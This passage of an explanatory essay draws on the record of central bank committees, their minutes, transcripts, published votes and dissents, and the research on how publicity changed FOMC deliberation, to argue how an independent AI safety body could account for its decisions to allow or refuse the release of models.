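# Published minutes, dissents and reasoned reports as accountability for independent AI safety bodies

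## Why an independent safety body has to explain its decisions

An independent AI safety body is a committee or agency whose central power is the release decision, which allows, restricts, delays or refuses the deployment of an AI model, whether to the public or inside a company. Advocates of such bodies usually want them insulated, meaning that nobody with an interest in the outcome can easily overrule the members, dismiss them or cut off their funding. Insulation protects the members' judgement, but it also weakens the ordinary ways of holding officials to account. Independent central banks have faced this problem for decades. They publish their votes, reasons and minutes (edited summaries of a meeting's discussion and decision), and their heads answer questions from legislators.

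Suppose a seven-member safety committee votes four to three to allow the release of a powerful new model. It then announces only that it has approved the model.

People who read that announcement can't tell that one changed vote would have stopped the release, or why the three opponents objected. The opponents may have doubted the test results, perhaps because the testers had only a few days with the model. They may have trusted the results but thought the remaining risk was too high. Or they may have accepted the model itself but wanted tighter conditions, such as a small group of first users. The developer would need to respond differently in each case, and so would a legislator deciding whether the committee has the right powers. If something goes wrong six months later, nobody outside the committee can tell whether the majority missed the danger or saw it and accepted the risk. The announcement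 would also look the same if the company had pressured the fourth member.

Interest-rate committees routinely disclose more than this. On 28 October 2026 the US committee voted 10–2 to leave rates unchanged. In its statement, reprinted in full in Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026), the committee named the dissenters, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, and said both preferred a quarter-point rise. Eight days later the British committee voted 8–1 to raise its rate to 4%, and the ninth member wanted 4.25%, according to Xinhua's *Bank of England raises benchmark interest rate to 4 pct* (2026). So the public knew that all nine British members wanted a rise and disagreed only about its size.

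### The interest-rate committee

A central bank manages a country's money, mainly by setting a short-term interest rate that affects what households and firms pay to borrow. Raising the rate discourages borrowing and spending, which tends to slow the rise in prices, and lowering it does the reverse. An interest-rate committee is the officials who vote on that rate. Its mandate is the job that elected politicians have given it, and an inflation target is a number for how fast prices should rise.

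In Britain the government sets the inflation target, 2%, and the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) decides how to reach it. The BBC's *Who are the MPC?* explains that five of the nine members are senior Bank of England officials and four are outside experts, whom the chancellor (the finance minister) appoints for renewable three-year terms. The Bank's *Monetary policy* describes how the members reach each of their eight decisions a year. Staff brief them on the latest data, they discuss the economy at one meeting and debate what to do at another, and at a final meeting the Governor proposes the policy he expects a majority to support. Each member has one vote, and the Governor breaks ties. The Bank asks anyone in the minority what they would have preferred. At noon the next day it publishes the decision and the minutes together.

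The American counterpart is the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) of the Federal Reserve, or Fed. The Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC* lists twelve voting members: the seven governors in Washington, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and four of the other eleven regional bank presidents, who serve one-year terms in rotation. The other presidents join the discussion but do not vote. Congress has given the committee two goals, maximum employment and price stability. The committee has traditionally held eight scheduled meetings a year, but Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026) reported in October that the chair, Kevin Warsh, was reducing the number.

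Politicians deliberately gave up the power to set interest rates. A rate cut can please voters fairly quickly, but the inflation that follows may not arrive until after the election. The Bank of England estimates that a rate change takes 18 to 24 months to have its full effect. The Treasury, a government department, set British rates until May 1997, when a new Labour government handed the decision to the Bank. The Fed is better protected from political pressure, because it runs on its own earnings instead of money that Congress votes each year, and its governors serve staggered 14-year terms. The Atlanta Fed's *The Fed's Structure* attributes these arrangements to a wish to limit day-to-day political influence.

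A developer with a finished model has short-term motives, rather like a finance minister before an election. The developer can earn revenue from the day of release, while much of the possible harm comes later and falls on other people. Governments have short-term motives too, such as keeping ahead of a rival country or looking firm after an incident.

In 2026, the United States restricted AI models without an independent safety body. Anthropic had to switch off its newly released model Fable 5 when the Commerce Department placed it under export controls, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials later lifted both restrictions through informal negotiations, Lawfare recounted. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the result a de facto licensing scheme. Silicon Valley leaders complained that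 the process was ad hoc, and by July the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models, Claims Journal (2026) reported. An informal negotiation may leave nothing that a third party can check, whereas a standing body with fixed procedures would at least give developers and the public a place to find decisions and the reasons for them.

### The accountability gap

Insulating a safety body creates an accountability gap, because its members hold considerable power and the people who live with the results can do little about how they use it. *How transparent are central banks?* (Eijffinger and Geraats, 2006) traces the public demand for openness to this gap. As central banks became more independent, people wanted more information in order to hold them to account. The Bank of England's *Inside the MPC*, an insider's description of its Monetary Policy Committee, adds a more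 practical reason. It argues that keeping inflation low is much easier if the public trusts the people setting policy and knows how they work.

Another way to narrow the gap is to take away the discretion. Michael Egesdal, Michael Gill and Martin Rotemberg noted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?* that several eminent economists, including Milton Friedman, wanted the FOMC to follow a known rule. Outsiders could then check whether the committee had obeyed it. An AI safety body could similarly follow a fixed threshold, for example by refusing any model that scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities. This is attractive, but it depends on the test continuing to measure the danger as models change, and somebody has to judge whether it still does. If the body makes any part of that judgement itself, it still has to explain its reasoning.

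Accountability can mean giving reasons, being questioned or facing consequences, and an institution may offer one without the others. The MPC gives reasons when it publishes minutes, but its members choose the wording and can leave out an awkward point. Questioning removes some of that control, because a legislator or journalist picks the subject. In 1993 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Fed, had to defend the secrecy of the FOMC's discussions to a committee of the House of Representatives, and the chair now takes questions from reporters after a decision.

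Consequences are the hardest part of accountability to combine with independence. New Zealand went furthest among the central banks Eijffinger and Geraats examined, because its government could dismiss the bank's head for missing the inflation target. The governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain could overrule a rate decision through a formal and usually restrictive procedure. These powers were explicit, so everyone could see when a government used them.

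*Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Cook voted for higher interest rates while President Trump, who wants lower ones, was trying to fire her over alleged mortgage fraud. Her lawyers call the allegation a pretext, and the Supreme Court sided with her over an earlier attempt to remove her. A power to dismiss members for misconduct can be used to punish them for their votes, which is why bodies insulated from political pressure restrict it.

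An independent safety body is deliberately shielded from most consequences, so its accountability depends more on giving reasons and answering questions. Giving reasons would put little pressure on the body if nobody could act on them, but legislators can still rewrite its mandate and governments can decline to reappoint a member. Published reasons give them better grounds for doing so than a single bad outcome does.

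### Five kinds of transparency

"Transparency" is too vague a word to help much in designing a safety body. In *Central Bank Transparency*, a survey of the theory, the economist Petra Geraats (2002) divides transparency into five types, according to which stage of a decision outsiders can see. The last column below extends her types to AI.

| Type | What outsiders learn | Central bank example | Equivalent for a release decision |
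|---|---|---|---|
| Political | The body's objectives and their order of priority | Britain's 2% inflation target | Which harms count, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Economic | The data, models and forecasts that members used | The Bank of England's release of the computer code for its economic model | Test results, and assumptions about who might misuse the model |
| Procedural | How members reached the decision | Minutes and voting records | The vote, and the main arguments on each side |
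| Policy | The decision, the explanation and the likely next step | The Fed's prompt announcement of decisions, a practice it adopted only in 1994 | The decision, its conditions and what would change it |
| Operational | How well the policy worked, including errors | The annual review of past forecast errors by the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank | Incidents after release, and safeguards that failed |

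Eijffinger and Geraats turned the scheme into an index of fifteen questions, three for each type, and scored nine central banks from 1998 to 2002. The average score rose from 8.9 to 10.7 out of 15. The scores are old, but they show how easily a body can be open in one respect and closed in another. In 2002, Australia and Canada earned full marks for political transparency but only one out of three for procedural transparency, because they published neither minutes nor votes. The public knew those banks' goals but had no official account of the debate over how to reach them. An AI safety body could similarly publish excellent test results without disclosing that its members had split 4–3.

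The two economists also sent each bank its scores to check. Every bank thought it deserved a higher score, in some cases by as much as five points, so an institution is probably a poor judge of its own openness.

More disclosure does not always help. Eijffinger and Geraats cited theoretical work in which an official announcement based on poor information makes matters worse, because people follow it and disregard what they know themselves. A safety body runs a similar risk if hospitals or banks treat its approval as a guarantee and stop doing their own checks. The body would reduce this risk somewhat by stating plainly what it did not know.

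Outsiders have to judge an AI safety body more by its reasoning than by its results, because AI has no good equivalent of the inflation target. Anyone can compare published inflation with a 2% target. But a safety body that prevents a catastrophe has no event to point to, and one that refuses a harmless model may never learn that the model was harmless.

### What an audience does to a committee

A committee working without outside scrutiny can fall into groupthink, which is a group's failure to test its shared assumptions because members value agreement. The psychologist Irving Janis gave the term this technical meaning in the early 1970s, through studies of foreign-policy failures such as the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961. He described capable advisers who kept their doubts to themselves and took one another's silence for agreement. Members of a safety committee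 might all assume, for example, that a model behaves in ordinary use as it did in testing. Their unanimous vote would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

Members behave differently when they know outsiders will read their work. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) distinguished two ways they might respond. Members may prepare more and take more care, which is the discipline effect, or they may suppress differing views for fear of how outsiders will judge them, which is the conformity effect.

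Discipline and conformity both start from a concern with reputation. If outsiders can see clearly how well a member performs, she has more reason to study the evidence before the meeting. But a member who is unsure of her own expertise may stay close to the group because she would rather not be wrong alone. Greenspan had this in mind in 1993 when he told legislators that publishing half-formed ideas would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Some theorists predict instead that members with a good sense of their own ability will take contrarian positions to look clever. In all these models newcomers feel the pressure most, since outsiders know least about them. Hansen and colleagues found signs of both discipline and conformity at the FOMC.

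Groupthink and the conformity effect can look alike to an observer, since both produce meetings with little open disagreement, but they have different causes and need different remedies. Groupthink comes from members' loyalty to one another, and knowing that outsiders will read the record may encourage a doubter to speak. The conformity effect comes from fear of those outside readers. AI specialists may be particularly exposed to it, since some of them will hope to work one day for a company whose model they are reviewing.

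### Who answers to whom

The phrase "AI safety body" covers institutions that owe explanations to different people.

A company's internal safety committee answers to the managers or directors who created it, and they can usually overrule or disband it. It has the easiest access to evidence but the least protection from interference. It gives its reasons first to the company's leadership, and the public sees them only if the company agrees or the law requires it.

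An outside auditor examines a model or a company's procedures and reports what it finds. It answers to whoever commissioned the work, so an auditor hired by the developer may have little say over what becomes public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes giving model evaluations to institutions with a record of serving the public interest, such as the research organisation RAND, but concedes that nobody has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. An auditor that has no power to make decisions mainly has to account for its methods: what it tested, what access it had, and how sure it is of its findings.

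A public authority gets its power from law and answers to legislators and the courts. It has the heaviest duty to explain because it can bind a company that disagrees, and the comparison with central banks suits it best. Some designs fit more than one of these categories. The regulator under discussion in Washington in July 2026 would have copied the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. Such a regulator would deal with both the industry and the government, and its founders would have to decide which of them receives the full reasons.

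### Where the comparison with central banks breaks down

Some of the evidence in a release decision is dangerous to publish. Central banks also keep secrets, but most of theirs stop being sensitive after a while. A leak of the MPC's vote on Wednesday evening could move markets, but by noon on Thursday the vote is public. Hazardous detail, meaning information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, can stay hazardous for years. One example is a working method for getting a model to assist with a biological weapon. Delaying publication, as central banks usually do with sensitive records, is therefore much less useful to a safety body.

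A release is also often harder to reverse than a rate change. The MPC can reconsider a rate in about six weeks, and a mistaken quarter-point change does limited damage in the meantime. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. Once a company has let people download a model, no authority can recall the copies. Minutes published weeks after such a release may improve the next decision, but they come too late for anyone to contest the decision about that release.

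## Minutes and transcripts: what gets recorded and how it changes discussion

A committee's published record leaves out much of what members say, and may reduce hours of argument to a few pages. At the Fed, staff record the meeting, transcribe the recording and write minutes from the transcript, and members can comment on the draft.

Whoever designs the record has to decide how much detail to include, whether to attribute views and votes to members by name, and how long to wait before publishing. The most detailed record is a transcript, which gives each person's words verbatim or lightly edited. A transcript makes it hard to leave out an awkward argument, though few people will read hundreds of pages to find it. Attribution lets outsiders judge individuals as well as the committee. Fed minutes mostly avoid names and report what "several participants" thought, so a reader learns roughly how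 common a view was but not who held it. Minutes published within weeks can inform the next decision, while a transcript published after five years mainly affects the speakers' reputations.

| Central bank | Minutes or similar account | Does it name members? | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Three weeks after the decision | In votes, but not in the discussion | Yes, after five years |
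| Bank of England | With the decision | In votes, and in a paragraph from each member | Policy meeting only, after eight years |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | About four weeks after the decision | No, and it gives no votes | None |
| Riksbank | Within about two weeks | Yes, in votes and discussion | None |

A body can make each of these choices separately. The Riksbank names its speakers almost at once but publishes no transcript, while the Fed keeps names out of the discussion in its minutes and publishes a near-verbatim transcript five years later. Practice also changes. Hansen and colleagues noted that the ECB published neither minutes nor transcripts as recently as 2014. A safety body could, for instance, name members in the minutes of a release decision without ever publishing a transcript.

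Much of the evidence about how a record changes discussion comes from a single episode at the Fed.

### The 1993 transcript release

The Fed had taped its rate-setting meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members knew about the tapes but believed that staff erased them afterwards. Staff did record over them, but only after typing up a nearly verbatim text of each meeting. Hardly any members knew that staff kept a copy of this text in the archive.

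Henry González, who chaired the House Banking Committee, was angry about the Fed's secrecy, and in October 1993 his committee held two meetings about it with Greenspan and other FOMC members. On 15 October, during a conference call to prepare for the second meeting, most FOMC members learned that transcripts of their past meetings existed. Greenspan was evasive with the legislators at first and resisted any verbatim release. The pressure grew, and the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year lag. In February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, but from November 1993 members could reasonably assume that transcripts of new meetings would be released too.

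The archive therefore holds a nearly complete record of the same committee talking when it believed its words were private, and then when it knew outsiders would eventually read every word. The change was a natural experiment, an accident of history that altered one condition for members who had not asked for it, most of whom did not expect it. The experiment was imperfect because four members had found out about the transcripts earlier in 1993. When Hansen and colleagues dropped those four from their analysis, the estimated effects tended to get larger.

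### Less disagreement in the room

Meade and Stasavage (2008) used the episode to test whether publicity discourages people from challenging the chair. The format of the meetings helped, because Greenspan proposed an interest rate before the other participants gave their views and the committee voted. The researchers read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and coded whether each participant voiced disagreement with the proposal and whether that person's vote matched.

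After 1993, participants were less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud, even when the researchers allowed for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. An earlier version of the work, *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2004), found the same for disagreement about the committee's "bias", its stated leaning on future policy.

They also used votes as a check. The Fed had published members' votes all along, so releasing transcripts should not have changed how members voted, and in their statistical model it did not. If the committee had simply become more harmonious, dissents (formal votes against the decision) should have fallen too.

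The raw counts show a less clear pattern. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) uses the same data but excludes 1993 and compares the four years before it with the four years after. Each period had 32 meetings and about 320 votes.

| Among voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced disagreements | 48 | 27 |
| of which by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissents | 35 | 13 |
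| of which by governors | 16 | 2 |
| Voiced disagreement, then a vote in favour | 27 | 16 |

Dissents fell by 63%, more than voiced disagreements did, although votes were published as before. Either members were coming to agree more for some other reason, or the transcripts affected votes indirectly, since a member who has kept quiet in the discussion will find it harder to vote against its result. Meade and Stasavage's finding that votes were unaffected depends on their model having accounted for everything else that changed.

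Swank and colleagues found no evidence that policy had become easier to agree on, which would have been an obvious explanation. The committee changed its rate ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one. Seven of the later changes were increases, some of them unwelcome to the Clinton administration. The rate was also outside the range that standard formulas would have recommended more often in the later period.

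### Longer speeches and fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues studied the whole conversation as well as open disagreement. They took the 19 members serving when the news broke and compared their words in the four years before and after. They also separated the two main parts of each meeting. In the economic discussion, members present a reading of the economy prepared over several weeks. In the policy discussion, they respond to the chair's proposal and to one another, so they improvise more.

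The researchers counted words, separate statements, questions and numbers. To analyse content, they used topic modelling, a statistical method that sorts text into themes without predefined categories. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities attached, so "inflation" might be very likely in one topic and rare in another. The method treats each speech as a mixture of topics and searches for the lists and mixtures that best account for the words people used. Using 40 topics, the researchers could measure how widely a member's remarks were spread across topics and how closely her mixture resembled her colleagues'.

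The last column below shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system. All figures are percentages of the average before the release.

| Measure | Economic discussion, all members | Policy discussion, all members | Policy discussion, extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% | No clear difference |
| Statements | No clear change | −16% | −34% |
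| Questions | No clear change | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers | +53% | +45% | +78% |

In the policy discussion, members spoke at greater length but less often, and asked far fewer questions. The average member had made about six statements per meeting and now made about one fewer. Members seem to have begun reading out prepared remarks.

The changes for all members do not prove that the transcripts caused them. After 1993 the Fed began to edit transcripts lightly for readability, and deleting short interruptions would reduce the count of statements even if nobody talked differently. The economy also changed, and what members discuss follows the business cycle. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a simple formula for setting interest rates, which may have made discussion at all central banks more technical. President Clinton later appointed several academic economists to the Fed, though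 the researchers largely avoided that problem by following only the 19 members already serving.

### Why newcomers should react most

To get closer to the cause, Hansen and colleagues relied on the theory of career concerns, which deals with people who work hard partly to build a reputation. Its standard model comes from the economist Bengt Holmström, and it predicts how much effort a person will choose:

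g′(aₜ*) = Σ βˢ · hε / (hₜ + s·hε), summed over s = 1, 2, 3, …

The left side is the added burden of a little more effort, as the prime indicates. Here a is the member's effort, such as hours spent studying the economy before a meeting, g(a) is the burden of that effort on her, and the asterisk marks the level she chooses at time t.

The right side is the benefit of the extra effort to her reputation. s is the number of periods into the future. β is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks distant rewards, because people care less about them. hₜ is how precisely outsiders already know her ability, and it grows over a career. hε is how precisely one period's performance reveals that ability. The fraction is the weight outsiders will put on today's performance when they judge her s periods from now. She keeps adding effort until the burden of a little more equals the benefit.

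Publishing transcripts raises hε, because outsiders can now see what each member contributed. Suppose hε doubles from 1 to 2. For a fairly new member with hₜ = 5, the fraction for the next period rises from 1/6 to 2/7, or from 0.17 to 0.29. For a veteran with hₜ = 20 it rises only from 0.05 to 0.09. Both have more reason to prepare, but the newcomer's incentive grows more. (The gap can narrow or vanish if outsiders know almost nothing about the newcomer, because even a blurred record already sways them a lot.)

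Newcomers should therefore show more of the discipline effect, and the theory predicts the same for the conformity effect. The researchers tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much one group changed with how much another group changed over the same period:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η·Expᵢₜ + φ·(Tₜ × Expᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here y is a measure such as the number of questions that member i asked at meeting t. The term α is that member's usual level, and δ covers whatever affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession, a new editing policy or a fashionable formula. Exp is the member's years in the Federal Reserve system, and η is the ordinary effect of an extra year. T is 0 before November 1993 and 1 afterwards, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The researchers wanted to estimate φ, which measures how the effect of experience changed once members knew about the transcripts.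 If editing removed the same number of interruptions from everyone, the reduction is included in δ and does not affect φ.

The results fit both effects. In the economic discussion, newcomers increased their use of numbers by about 48% more than veterans did and raised topics their colleagues were not covering, which is consistent with better preparation. In the policy discussion, they participated less, kept to a narrower set of topics and sounded more like everyone else. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the release had happened in October 1990, almost all of these differences disappeared, so the pattern probably did not predate the actual release.

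The evidence for preparation is firmer than the evidence that newcomers suppressed dissent. Their estimated probability of going along with Greenspan rose by only 3.5% relative to veterans, and the researchers inferred this from the topics people talked about. When they used Meade's hand-coded record of who actually disagreed, the difference was in the same direction but too uncertain to support a conclusion. The topic-based estimate also lost statistical significance in a model with 70 topics. An AI safety committee should probably worry more about the much larger drop in newcomers' questions and statements, because a member who has stopped asking questions may never learn enough to disagree.

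### Did the newcomers have more influence?

Better preparation and greater caution have opposite effects on how informative discussion is, so Hansen and colleagues tried to measure the net effect. They reasoned that if a member says something informative, colleagues will take up her topics. They compared each member's topics in the economic discussion with everyone's topics in the policy discussion that followed, and gave more credit for resembling people who were themselves influential. Google's PageRank ranks web pages on a similar principle. They also compared each meeting's policy discussion with the next meeting's.

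Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans on both comparisons. Their influence within a meeting rose by 2% to 7%, depending on the formula for similarity. Their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 2% to 12%. The researchers concluded that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect.

These gains are modest, and the comparison between meetings has a weakness. If newcomers have started to stick to the committee's usual agenda, their topics will resemble the next meeting's discussion whether or not anyone listened to them. The within-meeting result is more convincing, because newcomers were becoming less like their colleagues in the economic discussion, yet their colleagues still took up their topics. Influence over what a committee discusses does not necessarily lead to better decisions, and the researchers did not claim that American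 monetary policy had improved.

Later work suggests that the lost questions mattered. In *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes*, Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran (2025) analysed the transcripts with a model of how members respond to one another and found that members learn from each other during a meeting. Prepared speeches leave less room for such learning.

### Pre-meetings

People who dislike arguing on the record can argue elsewhere. In 1993 Greenspan warned that members would start to talk one-on-one beforehand, with the formal meetings "merely announcing already agreed-upon positions". Swank and colleagues built a model of why members would want a pre-meeting, an informal discussion before the recorded meeting.

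The committee's three members study the evidence and then must choose whether to keep or change a policy. A competent member reads the evidence correctly and an incompetent one guesses, but no member knows which kind she is. The public never finds out which decision was right, so it has to judge members by whether they agree. Competent members always reach the same view, so disagreement means that at least one member was guessing.

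Suppose the public initially believes that each of three members has a 50% chance of being competent. In the model, if all three agree, that estimate rises to 64% for each member. If one member dissents, the estimate stays at 50% for the other two and falls to 17% for the dissenter, a large drop for someone who may well have been right.

In private, the members can argue freely and then present a unanimous decision. But if everyone knows that they initially opposed a change, a decision to adopt it suggests that the evidence persuaded all three, so a committee that cares about its reputation may approve changes too readily. If the public can watch the whole discussion, the members' reputations no longer depend on which option they pick, so in the model they make the best decision that their evidence allows.

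But members can still avoid embarrassment by meeting privately first. If all three attend the pre-meeting, the public session becomes a performance and openness achieves nothing. If only two attend, they may agree on a position before hearing what the third member knows, and the decision can be worse than one made in secret. The public still gains something in that case, because it can at least see disagreement between the two and the third.

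The FOMC resembles the two-against-one version. The governors work in the same buildings in Washington, while the regional presidents are spread across the country. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described in his memoir how Greenspan visited each governor before a meeting to explain where he was leaning. Greenspan later used the governors' regular Monday meeting instead, which took place the day before the FOMC met, without the presidents. Meyer found the exchange there much more genuine than the prepared presentations that followed. In the counts above, governors' voiced disagreements fell by 71% after 1993, while the presidents' fell by about 29%, from 31 to 22.

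That fits the theory but does not prove it. Meyer arrived after the change, so his account cannot establish that Greenspan's visits were a response to it. Some of the governors were also different in the later period. Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they left out every governor except Greenspan, so private talks among governors cannot explain the change in how newcomers spoke.

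The US Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 restricts the most obvious kind of pre-meeting, an informal gathering of a whole federal board. The FOMC stays close to the Act's rules although the Act doesn't strictly bind it. One-to-one conversations are much harder to regulate. A safety body could require members to log them, but members of a small committee who share a corridor will always have some unrecorded discussions.

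### Did the decisions improve?

A committee can make better decisions with less disagreement if some of the earlier disagreement came from members' biases. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that this happened at the Fed. They assembled 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 and fitted a structural model to them. In a structural model, researchers specify what people want and know, then estimate the numbers that best explain how they behaved. They can also use the model to estimate what would have happened under the other rule.

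In the model the economy is either in a boom, when the right recommendation is a high interest rate, or in a recession, when it is a low one. Each member receives a private and imperfect signal about which it is. She recommends the high rate if

Pr(boom | her signal) ≥ π + Δ × R

The left side is how likely she thinks a boom is. π is her own bias. A member who especially dislikes raising rates in a recession has a high π and demands stronger evidence of a boom. R is how much better she expects to look if she recommends the low rate instead, and Δ is how much she cares about that. If she didn't care about her reputation, Δ would be zero and she would follow only her evidence and her bias.

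In the model, outsiders see only the committee's decision when meetings are secret, so a member's own recommendation hardly affects her reputation. With transcripts, they see each member's recommendation. They admire experts, whose recommendations change with the economy. A member who always wants low rates does not look like an expert, so she starts to hold back that view unless the evidence supports it. The researchers call this mimicking. On a safety committee, a member known for being alarmed or friendly to industry might moderate her recommendations in the same way.

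The researchers found that mimicking outweighed the harm from members distorting their views for the sake of reputation. Transparency raised the probability of a correct recommendation throughout the period, averaged over booms and recessions. But open disagreement with the chair fell by about ten percentage points among governors and by much less among presidents. The researchers then separated agreement driven by concern for reputation from agreement that arises naturally because members are looking at the same economy. Agreement driven by reputation rose among governors and fell among presidents.

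This is the best evidence that a published record can improve decisions, but it depends on several assumptions. Nobody observed the "correct" recommendation directly, so the model uses economic forecasts and the members' own recommendations to estimate whether each meeting took place in a boom or a recession. It also reduces every choice to high or low and assumes that outsiders admire a member who chooses correctly.

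The model also leaves out two effects that mattered in the earlier studies. It holds each member's information fixed, so it misses any improvement from better preparation. It also assumes each member makes a recommendation from her own signal without first hearing the others, so it misses any harm from members asking fewer questions or moving the debate to a pre-meeting. The researchers treat preparation as secondary because governors and presidents have large staffs, which a small safety body might not have.

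The overall result also depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Transparency reduced errors in recessions but increased them in booms, so someone who cared mainly about preventing inflation would have preferred secrecy. Approving a dangerous model and refusing a harmless one are rarely equally harmful, so a safety body cannot rely on the Fed's average result alone. It would need to know which kind of error transparency makes more common.

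### The Warsh Review

If publicity improves prepared arguments and damages improvised ones, a committee could publish only the prepared ones. The Bank of England adopted roughly this design after a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor and now its chair. At the time of the review, the Bank's rate-setters met over two days. By habit, they debated freely on the first day, and on the second they read out prepared statements explaining their positions.

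The Warsh Review built on that habit. It recommended that the Bank publish a transcript of the second day's discussion after eight years, but not of the first day's. The Bank adopted this in August 2015. Hansen and colleagues thought the split made sense given their results. Members have done their thinking by the second day, so a transcript gives them little reason to conform and more reason to argue carefully. A transcript of the first day could have made the debate sterile.

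A transcript of prepared statements contains only what each member chose to write, so a historian cannot use it to see who changed her mind on the first day or which objection persuaded her. The delay before publication is also longer than two three-year terms, so an outside member may have left before anyone can question her about what she said. Until the transcript is published, the public has to rely on the minutes for an account of the debate.

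The review therefore also called for the Bank to release the minutes with the decision. Previously they had come out about two weeks later, so people had to act on a decision without knowing the arguments behind it. Geraats objected to releasing everything at once. Four times a year the Bank also publishes a long report on the economy, so readers now receive the decision, the minutes and the forecasts together. Traders react within seconds, before anyone could have read the reasoning. Staff also have to write the minutes quickly, with less chance to reflect on the discussion.

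The case for publishing minutes with the decision is probably stronger for AI releases than for interest rates, because later minutes may come too late for anyone to contest the release. Few people need to trade on the announcement within seconds, so the body can usually delay it by a few days if the minutes take longer to draft.

### The Fed becomes quieter

Warsh became chair of the Fed in May 2026 and quickly began to reduce what it publishes about its decisions. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the statement after his first meeting as chair, in June, was 132 words, compared with 341 in April. It contained no forward guidance (hints about the likely next move). Warsh also set up a task force to review the Fed's communications, including its quarterly forecasts and press conferences.

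He makes a serious argument that investors have come to depend on the Fed's hints. He would rather they studied the economy for themselves, because the Fed could then learn something from market prices. If investors merely repeat what the Fed has told them, prices contain no new information. David Andolfatto, a former economist at the St. Louis Fed, agreed that forward guidance has flaws but told Rugaber that the chair should replace it with a plan for how the Fed will respond to surprises. The Fed can drop forward guidance and still explain the decisions it has already made.

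Warsh's cut in meetings also means fewer decisions. *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?* (Gerlach 2026) reports that the committee will set rates at seven meetings in 2027 and six in 2028, down from eight. The other meetings will deal with broader strategy. The law requires only four meetings a year, so Warsh doesn't need permission from Congress. By 2028 the public will have a quarter fewer votes each year to judge the members by, and Gerlach expects that each decision may involve a larger change.

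Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, is more worried about the quality of the explanations. In September the committee voted unanimously to raise rates, and in October it voted to hold them. Two days later, Tom Barkin, president of the Richmond Fed, said in a radio interview that the committee had signalled a gradual approach in September, which would explain the pause. In *Interrogating confusion at the Fed*, Sahm (2026) found no such signal in the September documents. The statement gave a faster return to 2% inflation as the reason for the rise, and the minutes, published three weeks later, did not mention gradualism.

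Barkin may have been describing his own impression of the meeting, or a real understanding among the members that the minutes left out. Sahm accepts his account. She would have voted with the two dissenters in October, but she thinks the decision to hold was defensible and objects mainly that the reasoning was obscured. She now advises readers to ignore the Fed's statements and minutes and to follow the speeches of John Williams, the committee's vice chair. If the five-year rule survives, outsiders won't be able to check Barkin's account against the September transcript until at least 2031.

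## Recorded votes and published dissents

When a committee edits its minutes, it can soften an argument more easily than a vote, because each member either supported the decision or opposed it and anyone can add up the result. A vote also contains no hazardous detail, so a safety body that could not publicly explain its concerns about a model could still report that its members had split 4–3.

### How much of a vote to publish

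The European Central Bank announces its decisions without a vote count. Its president may tell reporters whether everyone agreed, but the reporters have no record to check this against.

Australia's central bank publishes how many board members voted each way on interest rates, but not their names. A 2023 review of the bank recommended this, The Adviser reported, and the bank began in July 2025 with a 6–3 vote to hold its rate at 3.85%. MPA's *Why did the RBA decide against cutting interest rates?* pointed out that the Bank of England, by contrast, says who voted which way. In March 2026 the board voted 5–4 to raise the rate from 3.85% to 4.10%, with the minority preferring to leave it unchanged, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board*. The governor, Michele Bullock, told reporters that all nine members agreed another rise was needed and differed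 only over timing, according to Shepparton News. She may well have been right, but a member of the minority who saw the disagreement differently could not have corrected her in public without giving up anonymity.

The Fed names its dissenters on the day of the decision and states what they would have preferred, as it did for Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack in October 2026. It gives their reasons later, in the minutes, usually in a few lines.

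The Bank of England discloses the most about its members' votes. In November 2025 the MPC voted 5–4 to hold its rate at 4%, and for the first time its minutes included a signed paragraph from each of the nine members. *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (Bank of England, 2025) therefore gave readers much more information than the Australian statement did about an identical count. Four members of the British majority were worried that inflation would persist. The fifth, Governor Andrew Bailey, thought the risks had become more balanced, expected further cuts if inflation kept easing, and wanted more than one month of good data first. Readers could see that he was the member most likely to change sides, while Australians had no way to identify the equivalent member of their own board.

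### Why members may hide disagreement

Publishing votes can discourage dissent even when nobody threatens the dissenter, because disagreement can make both sides look less competent.

A two-person version of Swank and colleagues' pre-meeting committee shows the arithmetic. Each member has a 50% chance of being an expert, who always sees whether a model is safe, while a non-expert guesses and is right half the time. As before, neither knows which kind she is, and an observer never learns the truth. In 16 such committees, the average outcome would be:

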